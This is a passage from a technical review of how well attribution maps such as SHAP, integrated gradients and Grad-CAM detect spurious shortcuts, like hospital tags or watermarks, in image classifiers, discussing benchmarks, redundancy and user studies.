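Kim and colleagues also used the caption-free accuracies to support their own method, TCAV. TCAV finds a direction in a layer's activity that corresponds to a concept, such as "cab photograph", and counts how many of a class's images would get a higher score if their activity moved in that direction. The TCAV scores for the photograph closely followed the accuracies. This agreement has the same limitation, because the accuracies only measured whether the photograph alone was enough to classify the image.

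### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put the spurious feature in the background. They pasted every bird in their training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. The network classified pictures of sky and bamboo without animals with 97% accuracy. They took this to confirm that it had learned the spurious association, and expected its maps to highlight the background.

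The test compared the maps from 15 methods with two ideal maps. The first gave all the credit to the background and none to the animal. The second adjusted the first by the credit the method gave to the same background without an animal. The comparison used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and was almost 0 for random maps.

| Method | Similarity to the first ideal map | Similarity to the second |
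|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, and the last two methods are variants of SmoothGrad. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could identify a spurious background. However, VarGrad was the best of the 15 methods by the second standard and next to last by the first, so a method's score depended heavily on the choice of ideal map.

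Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, rejected both standards. They trained a model on the same dataset and found that it was accurate on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on the two together. The 97% had already shown that the background was sufficient, and this result showed that the animal was too. A map that gave the animal half of the credit could therefore be right, but it would score poorly against the first ideal map.

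The second ideal map has a related problem, because the correct credit for a background can be lower when an animal is present. Under the OR rule, the background's Shapley value is 1 when it is the only feature and 1/2 when the animal is there too. Zhou and colleagues also point out that cutting an animal out of a picture leaves a hole in the shape of the animal. If the credit lies on everything except a dog-shaped area, the network might still be using the dog's outline, which is visible at the edge of that area.

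Kim's team removed the spurious feature, and Adebayo's team removed the genuine one. Each network still did well, so Kim's team concluded that theirs relied mainly on the photograph, and Adebayo's team concluded that theirs relied on the background. Both inferences were mistaken, because a network that follows the OR rule would do well in both tests.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to use attribution maps to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for sale. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5, the median ratings for a normal classifier were 4, 4 and 3 for the three kinds of map. The median ratings for a classifier trained on spurious backgrounds were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

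### Dogs pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested whether a method gives a feature more credit in a network that needs it more. This test doesn't require knowing how much credit the feature should get. They pasted ten kinds of object into ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 pictures of each pairing, and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Since every object appeared equally often in every scene, neither feature could substitute for the other. The scene network was 95.5% accurate without the objects and 9.8% accurate, about chance, when grey replaced the scene. The test's expected answer, that an object should get more credit in the object network than in the scene network, is therefore correct for this pair.

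Their second experiment used redundant features. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, adding a dog to every training picture of certain scene types. In the first network's training set, only bamboo forests had dogs. In the tenth network's set, all ten scene types did, so the dog carried no information about the scene. They then tested each network on bamboo forests with and without the dog.

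| Scene types with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with dog | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Accuracy without dog | 78% | 77% | 81% | 75% | 78% | 81% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

Yang and Kim measured the dog's importance by the drop in accuracy and checked whether the attribution to the dog followed it. TCAV and Grad-CAM followed it best, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed from one network to the next.

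Zhou and colleagues object that a network could always identify the scene from the background alone, so it need not use the dog even when the dog goes with the label. The table partly answers this objection. The first network's accuracy fell by 19 points without the dog, and a network that ignored the dog should do equally well without it. But Zhou and colleagues also note that removing the dog takes the picture outside the training distribution. Every bamboo forest in the first network's training set had a dog, so some of the drop could come from the network never having seen one without a dog.

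The drop in accuracy also measures whether the dog is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. In 78% of the pictures the first network identified the forest without the dog, but the dog might have been enough in those pictures too. Testing the dog in another scene would have shown whether it was. If the network followed a strict OR rule, removing the dog would not lower accuracy at all, and the benchmark would score the dog as unimportant.

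A third test in the benchmark has a similar weakness. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's scores almost unchanged, then counted extra credit on the dog as an error. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and plain gradients changed the dog region's credit by more than 10% in over 80% of the pictures. This is a reasonable test for false alarms, but adding a second sufficient feature to a saturated network can also leave the scores unchanged. Khakzar and colleagues guarded against this in their two-patch experiment by checking that the null patch had no effect with or without the working patch.

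### Label reassignment

Zhou and colleagues wanted a training set on which no network could do well without the spurious feature. Their remedy is to weaken the genuine one. They keep each image's original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, and then add the spurious feature according to the new label. A network that ignores the addition can expect an accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

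If the network's accuracy is higher, it must be using the addition, unless the difference is due to chance on a finite test set. At r = 0.9, for example, a network that ignores the addition and is right 90% of the time has about a 0.8% chance of scoring at least 95% on 200 test images.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 X-rays have a lesion, the researcher reassigns the labels, and every image whose new label is "diseased" gets a tag. The table uses the four-cell count for several values of r.

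| r | Both | Lesion, no tag | Tag, no lesion | Neither | Lesion only | Tag only | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 350 | 70% | 100% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At r = 0.5, the lesion carries no information about the new label, and only the tag-only rule does well. At r = 1, no label has changed, and the network can use either feature, as in the bird and dog pictures. The procedure therefore reliably establishes which feature the network uses only when it removes this redundancy.

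Zhou and colleagues also changed where a correct map may put its credit. A network can label an X-ray "healthy" because the corner has no tag, in which case the empty corner deserves credit. They therefore count credit inside the "joint effective region", which contains every pixel that any of the additions could have changed, whether or not this particular image has one. If s_i is the score of pixel i, the region's share of the credit is

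$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{region}}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}.$$

Outside the region, nothing can explain an accuracy above p*.

The image experiments used a ResNet-34, trained from scratch on photographs of easily confused bird species. The five possible additions were a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of altered colour, a stripe of noise, and a watermark reading "IMG" followed by four digits. In the main experiment, the team trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and changed only images with the new label "positive". The team then examined the maps of the 70% of networks that had a test accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the credit should have been inside the region.

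None of the five methods (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its credit in a region covering 40% of the image. A random map would put 40% there, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to a perfect score. SHAP often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. LIME also has trouble with absence, because it can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one.

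The team also followed the maps during training. As a network's accuracy rose, its reliance on the addition must have risen too, but only SHAP with watermarks showed a clear increase in credit. In another 100 runs, they varied how visible the addition was, for instance by changing the watermark's font size from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave more credit to larger watermarks, although the networks also used small ones. This is a weakness in a tool for finding shortcuts, because people are least likely to notice faint ones without help.

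These failures show that maps can miss a spurious feature even when it is the only informative one. The genuine feature was useless at r = 0.5, so the failures did not come from dividing credit between two sufficient features. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first test their attribution method on a network guaranteed to use a known feature.

### The credit expected at higher values of r

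When r is above 0.5, both the original picture and the addition carry information, and the expected credit depends on the definition. Zhou and colleagues used Shapley values of accuracy. Let M be the region with the addition and O the rest of the image, and let a(·) be the expected accuracy when only the stated parts are available. Then

$$v(M)=\tfrac12\big[a(M)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(O)\big],$$

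$$v(O)=\tfrac12\big[a(O)-a(\varnothing)+a(M\cup O)-a(M)\big].$$

With balanced labels, a(∅) is 0.5. If the network's accuracy is p and the addition identifies the label perfectly, a(M) and a(M ∪ O) are both p. The two values then add up to p − 0.5, and the share of M is

$$\frac{2p-0.5-a(O)}{2p-1}\;\ge\;\frac{2p-0.5-r}{2p-1},$$

because the original picture can't give an accuracy above r. For a near-perfect network, p is close to 1 and the bound becomes 1.5 − r. At least 80% of the credit should go to the addition at r = 0.7, and at least 50% at r = 1.

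The team tested this with 120 networks, covering the five additions, six values of r from 0.5 to 1 and four pairs of species. All had a test accuracy above 95%. For watermarks, the credit assigned by SHAP fell clearly as r rose, while the credit assigned by the gradient followed the predicted range only on images that had a watermark. The other additions showed no such trend, even with SHAP. Whether the two species looked alike also made no clear difference, although the birds themselves should be a more useful feature when they look different.

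The bound is of limited use for checking what a network does. At r = 0.7 every combination of lesion and tag occurs in the data, so a perfect network must follow the tag in all of them, and changing the lesion would never change its answer. The lesion's interventional Shapley value is therefore 0. The bound allows the lesion a share of up to 20% because a(O) measures how well someone could guess the label from the lesion. Conditional Shapley values have the same problem. The bound does still permit the correct share for the tag, which is 100%.

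At r = 1, a network might use only the lesion, and a correct map would then give the tag no credit. But the tag still identifies the label in the data, so the formula sets a(M) to p and requires the map to give the tag at least half of the credit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a(M) = p follows from applying the Shapley formula mechanically, and they leave open whether that value is reasonable.

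The accuracy check also weakens before r reaches 1. At r = 0.9 the OR rule scores 95%, so a network just above that threshold may be combining both features. It must be using the tag, but the test doesn't show how.

### Choosing the rule by filling the cells

A researcher who wants a network with a particular rule can include every combination of features and label each one as the rule requires. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, did this in a benchmark called SMERF. Its small black images can contain a letter (A, B or none), a large box and a small box, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or "buckets". The procedure is:

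1. Choose a rule, such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise".
2. Generate thousands of images for each bucket, with the objects in random places, and label them by the rule.
3. Train a network on all of them.
4. Measure its accuracy on new images from each bucket separately.

The earlier experiments lacked the last step. Accuracy was 100% on most buckets, and the lowest for any bucket under any rule was 90%. Some rules leave a bucket without a label. For example, if the letter alone decides the answer, an image without a letter has no correct answer. SMERF leaves such images out, so the network's behaviour on them is unknown.

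SMERF has seven rules. Two each depend on a single object, one is an AND rule for the boxes, and four are switching rules, in which one object determines which of the others matters. Under the first two rules, most methods put more than half of their credit on the right object on average, though the share fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image. Under the other five, only a version of layer-wise relevance propagation passed that threshold in every bucket tested, and only under the AND rule. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a viewer could not tell the rules apart.

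None of the seven is an OR rule, but adding one would be easy. The training set would contain 250 X-rays for each combination of lesion and tag, labeled "healthy" only if they have neither. The OR rule would then score 100%, the lesion-only and tag-only rules 75%, and the AND rule 50%. This training set would be unrealistic, because healthy patients with a tag would be labeled "diseased", but it would produce a network whose rule is known.

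One of the switching rules contains a similar case. If the small box is present, the letter determines the answer, and B gives 1. If the small box is absent, the answer is 1 when the large box is present. For an image with both boxes and a B, the answer key credits the small box and the letter but not the large box. If the small box were removed, though, the large box alone would produce the same answer. A method that accounts for such changes could reasonably give the large box some credit, which Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar would count as an error. Even when researchers control the rule and so know what the network does, they still have to decide what a map should show.

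### Deletion and retraining scores

Other tests, such as the deletion curve, have no known correct answer to compare the map with. Zhou and colleagues point out that under an OR rule, whichever feature a deletion test removes first will look useless, because the other keeps the output unchanged. The output falls only when the second feature is removed, so that feature appears responsible for the whole drop.

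Deletion also produces pictures unlike those in training, which can itself lower accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the photographs still contained most of the information.

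The "remove and retrain" test, or ROAR, makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels, trains networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. A good attribution method should cause a large drop in accuracy. By this standard, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were much better.

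But the retrained network can learn another feature. Suppose every diseased patient's X-ray has both the lesion and the tag, and the original network uses only the tag. A correct map highlights the tag. ROAR removes the tag, the new network learns the lesion, and accuracy stays at 100%, so the map looks worthless even though it is correct.

If only half of the diseased patients have a tag, ROAR gives different results for the two features but still provides little information about the original network. A new network trained on images without the tag still reaches 100% accuracy, because the lesion is enough. Removing the lesion instead lowers accuracy to 75%, because the new network can use only the tag (unless the shape of the erased area reveals the lesion). Maps that highlight the lesion therefore score better on ROAR, whichever feature the original network used.

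Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. They recommend removing varying fractions of the pixels, from 10% to 90%, and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. This can reveal that a set of features is redundant in the data, but not which of them the original network used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) similarly finds that ROAR's results partly reflect the structure of the data, independently of the model and the quality of the maps, and advises against ranking methods by ROAR alone.

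### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks make it more certain how the model behaves, but they do not agree on how much credit each feature should get. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand so that each computes a known rule, such as OR or AND. They argue that correct attributions can be reliably derived from a dataset only for a handmade network, because many models can fit the same data. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in the bird and dog pictures.

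Even with a handmade OR network, the benchmark's designer has to choose which attribution scores count as correct. When both inputs are true, occlusion gives each input a score of 0 and the Shapley value gives each 1/2, and both results follow correctly from the network's rule. If the benchmark uses one set of scores as ground truth, it will penalize a method that perfectly implements the other definition.

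*XAI-Units* also includes images of shapes or dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. In the balanced version, every combination of foreground, background and colour appears equally often, while in the imbalanced version some objects appear more often on particular backgrounds. The benchmark scores maps by how well the credit they assign matches the foreground. This seems fair for the balanced version, where the background doesn't help classify the image. But a network trained on the imbalanced version could use the background, and a map that accurately showed this would score badly.

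Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the answer key from the trained model itself. They build on a benchmark of artificial birds made of separate parts, such as beaks and wings, and extend it to black-and-white images, tables and time series. The correct credit for a part S_j is the change in output when that part alone disappears:

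$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j).$$

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use artificial data, so they can remove a part without leaving a hole. They also state that the correct credit should describe the model even when it relies on a spurious correlation, which is the right standard for finding shortcuts. But their formula is the same as occlusion. On an X-ray with both features under the OR rule, a method that shows neither feature would get full marks, and one that shows both would be marked wrong. They found significant limitations in the nine methods they tested as a group, but for redundant parts, a low score in their framework might only mean that a method doesn't imitate occlusion.

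*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a better test of reliance. It adds a patch to a varying share of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and reports accuracy on dogs without the patch and ships with it. Both accuracies fell as the share of patched dogs grew. The drop on unpatched dogs shows that the network relied on the patch to recognize some dogs, and the drop on patched ships shows that the patch could make it misclassify a ship.

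For a patched ship, the method under test finds the ten training images that did most to push the network towards a wrong answer and measures what share of their attribution falls on the patch. This share rose with the errors on ships. That is good evidence that the method responds to the network's reliance on the patch, because the errors measure that reliance independently of any map.

### What a mixed-set test needs to report

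The two accuracies in the dog and ship experiment are the ones that separate the four rules. For the X-rays, they are:

| Rule | Accuracy on diseased patients with no tag | Accuracy on healthy patients with a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 100% | 100% |
| Tag only | 0% | 0% |
| OR | 100% | 0% |
| AND | 0% | 100% |

The first column alone can't distinguish the OR rule from the lesion-only rule, and the second alone can't distinguish the OR rule from the tag-only rule. Real networks usually fall between these extremes, so the average output for each of the four combinations is more informative than accuracy alone. Readers also need the number of training images in each combination to see which combinations are new to the network.

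These figures have to come from the same network that produced the maps. An average over ten networks could hide the fact that six use the tag and four don't. With several networks of each kind, a researcher can check whether the credit on the tag rises with the measured reliance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* describes a way to make such comparisons over a whole dataset. The method divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by credit, and compares the rankings of different models using permutation tests, which shuffle the data to estimate the effect of chance.

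One network, the control, should be trained on images in which the tag is unrelated to the label. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that features receive credit for being conspicuous rather than for being useful to the task. If a map highlights the tag as strongly in the control network as in the others, the highlight is not evidence of a shortcut. A region's share of the credit should also be compared with its share of the image. SHAP, for example, put 69% of its credit in a region covering 40% of the image. The credit should be reported separately for images with and without the tag.

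Even then, the experimenter knows which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) points out that earlier tests assumed a known spurious signal, and its user study examined the harder task of finding an unexpected one.

Finally, removing the tag from this X-ray and adding it to a healthy patient's X-ray have different effects under the OR rule, so the test designer has to specify which effect a correct map should show.

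## Missed shortcuts and false alarms in trained models

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some networks that relied on a planted feature and others that did not. They decided which models had a shortcut by adding a tag to images that had none, and they compared the maps of the two groups.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

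The networks had three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming ten breeds of dog. In each task the team planted a signal in one class of the training images ("pre-puberty" for the hands). The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

To check that a network relied on the signal, the team took images without it that the network did not assign to the planted class j, added the signal, and counted how many changed to that class:

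$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with signal})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big).$$

A network with a score above 0.85 counted as a "spurious model". A "normal model" had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

For the lung X-rays, the lesion-only rule would score 0, and the tag-only and OR rules would both score 1. The AND rule would score 0.5 on untagged X-rays from equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients. It classifies all of these X-rays as healthy, and adding the tag changes its output only for the diseased half. So the cut-offs exclude the AND rule, but they can't distinguish a model that uses the tag-only rule from one that uses the OR rule.

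The team compared maps by structural similarity, in three ways:

- Known-signal detection (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's map of a tagged image with an expected map that gives the tag all the credit.
- Cause for concern (CCM) compares the two models' maps of the same untagged image. If they look alike, the untagged image gives no warning of the shortcut.
- False alarm (FAM) compares the two models' maps of the same tagged image. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's map with the expected map for the spurious model.

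These are the results for the tag:

| Measure | Gradient, hands | SmoothGrad, hands | Integrated gradients, hands | Guided backpropagation, hands | Range, knees | Range, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |
| FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |

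Adebayo's team concluded that maps can confirm a visible shortcut if the user already suspects it and looks at images that contain it. Without such images, the maps did not reliably reveal the shortcut. They also tended to highlight the tag in models that did not rely on it.

The false alarms are clearest for the dogs. With plain gradients, the normal model's maps were closer to the expected tag-only map (0.76) than the spurious model's were (0.71). Someone who judged the two models by how much their maps looked like a highlighted tag would have mistaken the normal model for the spurious one.

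Blurred backgrounds were harder to detect even in images that had them, with K-SSD between 0.13 and 0.35. But another table in the paper's appendix has values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the finding about blur is less certain than the one about tags.

### Problems with the expected map and the similarity scores

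The expected map has the same weakness as the first ideal map for the birds and dogs, because a map that correctly split the credit between two sufficient features would score lower. This can happen only when the tagged hand belongs to a child who really is in the "pre-puberty" group and the bones are sufficient too, since nothing but the tag supports that label in an older child's image.

We can't tell from the spurious score how often this happened, because it doesn't measure whether the model still recognises pre-puberty hands without a tag. The model may well have been able to, since it had to use the bones to tell the other four age groups apart. But if every pre-puberty hand in training had a tag, the model had little reason to learn what such a hand looks like. Measuring its accuracy on untagged pre-puberty hands would show whether it did.

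The team's interpretation of the similarity scores is also open to doubt. On its own scale, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. Except for guided backpropagation, the CCM scores for the tag range from 0.32 to 0.42. So on untagged images the two models' maps were only weakly similar, which is poor evidence that nothing distinguished them.

A user might still not have noticed, because users normally have one model and no shortcut-free copy to compare it with. Two normal models with different random starting weights could also produce maps that differ this much, and a CCM of 0.37 is hard to interpret in either direction without a baseline from such models.

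In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) applied the same measures to maps of random noise, which contain no information about any model. The noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD and 0.996 on both CCM and FAM, about the same as artificial maps designed to be ideal. But Adebayo's team reports a similarity below 0.00023 for two images of random noise. The two teams must have used different settings or very different pictures, so a fixed scale for "weak" or "high" can't apply to both.

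### Why an untagged image can give an ordinary map

The conclusion about untagged images follows from the OR rule, so it doesn't depend on the similarity scores. For a diseased patient with a lesion and no tag, g = 1 and s = 0 in the formula 1 − (1 − g)(1 − s). Hiding the empty corner doesn't change the output, and the gradient for the tag is 1 − g = 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also give the corner 0, because it is the same in the X-ray and the baseline. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give the lesion all the credit, as they would in a model with no shortcut. The map correctly explains this patient's diagnosis, but it doesn't show what the model would do with a tag.

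In an untagged healthy X-ray, g = 0, so the gradient for the tag is 1, and a gradient map could in principle highlight the empty corner. But that gradient describes a tag fading in evenly, and a real network may not respond to slightly brighter pixels until they start to form letters.

An attribution map can highlight a shortcut's usual location even when the mark is absent, at least if the mark is simple and always in the same place. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network whose shortcut was a white square in a fixed corner, and whose accuracy fell from 98% to 63% without the square. On marked images, the brightest point of the map was on the square 96% of the time for plain gradients and 100% for Grad-CAM. On clean images, it was still in that corner 56% and 92% of the time, compared with 0% for a network without the shortcut. The gradient may have been large there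 because brightening the corner is a step towards a white square. The empty corner could also have served as evidence for another class.

People still draw strong conclusions from ordinary maps. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) presents a chest X-ray classifier and applies seven attribution methods to confirmed positive cases of 14 findings. It concludes that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy rather than on confounders in the dataset. But the genuine feature is present in confirmed positive cases, so a model that followed the OR rule could produce the same maps, especially for patients without a tag.

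Recent evidence from ordinary X-rays, with no planted shortcut, also suggests that a plausible map is weak evidence that a finding is correct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer at one hospital system and tested them there and at hospitals in California and Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest, where 1 means no more than chance. The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps had medians between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect positive findings, and fewer than 3% fell below 1.

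They then tested whether this concentration could separate correct findings from incorrect ones. For the convolutional network at the training hospital, it had an AUC of 0.484, no better than guessing, while the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.646. Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. These errors need not come from shortcuts, since a model can base its decision on the lungs and still be wrong. But a reader who trusted decisions because their maps centred on the chest would have trusted many wrong ones.

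### What people concluded from the maps

Adebayo's team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. As in the team's 2020 study, each person rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. The team warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals, but not the others. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions.

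| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV has an advantage here because someone must name the tag as a concept before TCAV can score it. The method is therefore useful for checking a suspected shortcut, but it doesn't help people find one they don't already suspect.

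The SmoothGrad maps still seem to have made people hesitate. Without a warning, people who saw them gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, and people who saw only predictions gave it 4, a difference the team reports as statistically significant. But a median of 3 is far from catching the problem, and some of these people would presumably have approved the classifier.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

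The false alarms in the 2022 study raise the possibility that maps highlight a tag because it is easy to see. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience*, using three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a pale translucent watermark over part of their upper half. In the balanced version, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third version had no watermarks.

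They trained small convolutional networks on each version, tested each network on all three, and averaged the results over 25 combinations of data splits and starting weights. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat.

| Training set | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested on images without watermarks |
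|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the confounded networks used the watermark, and the figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Let A be the chance that such a network ranks a marked dog above an unmarked cat, and B the chance that it ranks an unmarked dog above a marked cat. If both animals are marked or both unmarked, assume that the chance is 0.863, the network's AUROC on images without watermarks. Counting the pairs in the balanced and confounded test sets gives

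$$0.5(0.863)+0.25A+0.25B=0.790,$$
$$0.32(0.863)+0.64A+0.04B=0.923.$$

The solution is A ≈ 0.98 and B ≈ 0.45, so when the watermark and the animal indicated different classes, the network was wrong slightly more often than right. The shortcut was serious enough that a useful attribution map should look quite different for a network that has it than for one that doesn't.

The team measured the average importance of a pixel inside the watermark, divided by the average over the whole picture. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the usual credit. These are the averages for marked pictures of cats:

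| Training set | Deconvolution | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermark | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

(Deconvolution is a relative of guided backpropagation, Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP values from gradients, and the last two methods are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.)

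The watermark got almost as much credit in the balanced networks, where it was useless, as in the confounded ones. It got the most credit in networks trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no trained network, gave it 1.79.

Across all three kinds of network, whether the test picture had the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure (R²), depending on the method. In a comparison of only the confounded and balanced networks, the training set explained at most 3% of the variation.

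We should expect presence to have some effect, because an absent watermark often should get no credit. Suppose a perfect method gave credit only when the watermark was present and the network was confounded. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures, and of confounded and balanced networks, presence, training set and their interaction would each explain a third of the variation. For this pair of networks, presence actually explained 61–70% and training set 2–3%, so the methods fell far short of that standard.

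### How brightness can mislead

Part of the reason is how the methods calculate attribution. Integrated gradients multiply a pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. If the baseline is all zeros and white is coded as 1, a pale watermark is as far from the baseline as a pixel can get. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coding reversed, with white as 0 and black as 1. The pictures looked the same, and the networks' accuracy hardly changed. But integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now generally assigned lower attribution to the watermark's area when the watermark was present than when it was absent. (Integrated gradients showed no clear change in the networks trained without watermarks.) Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still highlighted the watermark, perhaps because they respond more to edges.

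In a further experiment, the team darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar pictures and 0.64 when brightness no longer correlated with the class. Yet for every attribution method except deconvolution, the credit given to lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned.

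"False alarm" may not be quite accurate for the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images, so the unfamiliar mark disturbed them, and some of the importance the maps assigned to it could be accurate. A balanced network might also use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies beneath them. In either case, the map would correctly show that the pixels matter but would mislead someone who took it as proof of a shortcut. The experiment also used only one small type of network and each method's default settings, and it did not control how much information the animals themselves provided.

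The published averages and standard errors for integrated gradients suggest that the evidence is weak. Among marked cat pictures, the averages for confounded and balanced networks (1.89 and 1.72) differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. If the values follow bell curves of equal width, observing a typical confounded value of 1.89 multiplies the odds that the network has the shortcut by only about 1.3, and observing a typical balanced value of 1.72 divides them by the same amount. A starting probability of 50% would become about 56% or 44%. Because the averages are over five networks, a single network's map would probably be even weaker evidence.

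This complicates the claim that maps under-report shortcuts. When the lesion is also sufficient, redundancy can lower the tag's score through saturation or split credit. At the same time, the tag's brightness and sharp edges can raise its score for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. The two errors may cancel, so that the map for a model with an OR rule still highlights the tag. Whether a map highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence of whether the model uses it. The watermark experiment doesn't show that redundancy is harmless, because it didn't compare pictures in which the animal was enough for the label with pictures in which it was not.

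Maps that only mark what stands out in a picture may also make a classifier harder to predict. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which people tried to predict the answers of a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Those who trained with maps of the visually conspicuous parts of each picture, made without reference to the classifier, predicted its answers less well than people who had seen no maps.

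### Experiments in which maps found the shortcut

Other experiments have had better results. In the one closest to the hospital-tag example, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (*Right for the Wrong Reason*, 2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and none of the negative ones. This is the one-sided mixture, with q as the percentage of positive images altered. Accuracy on test sets with the same mixture rose with q, and the AUC was almost 1 when q was 100%.

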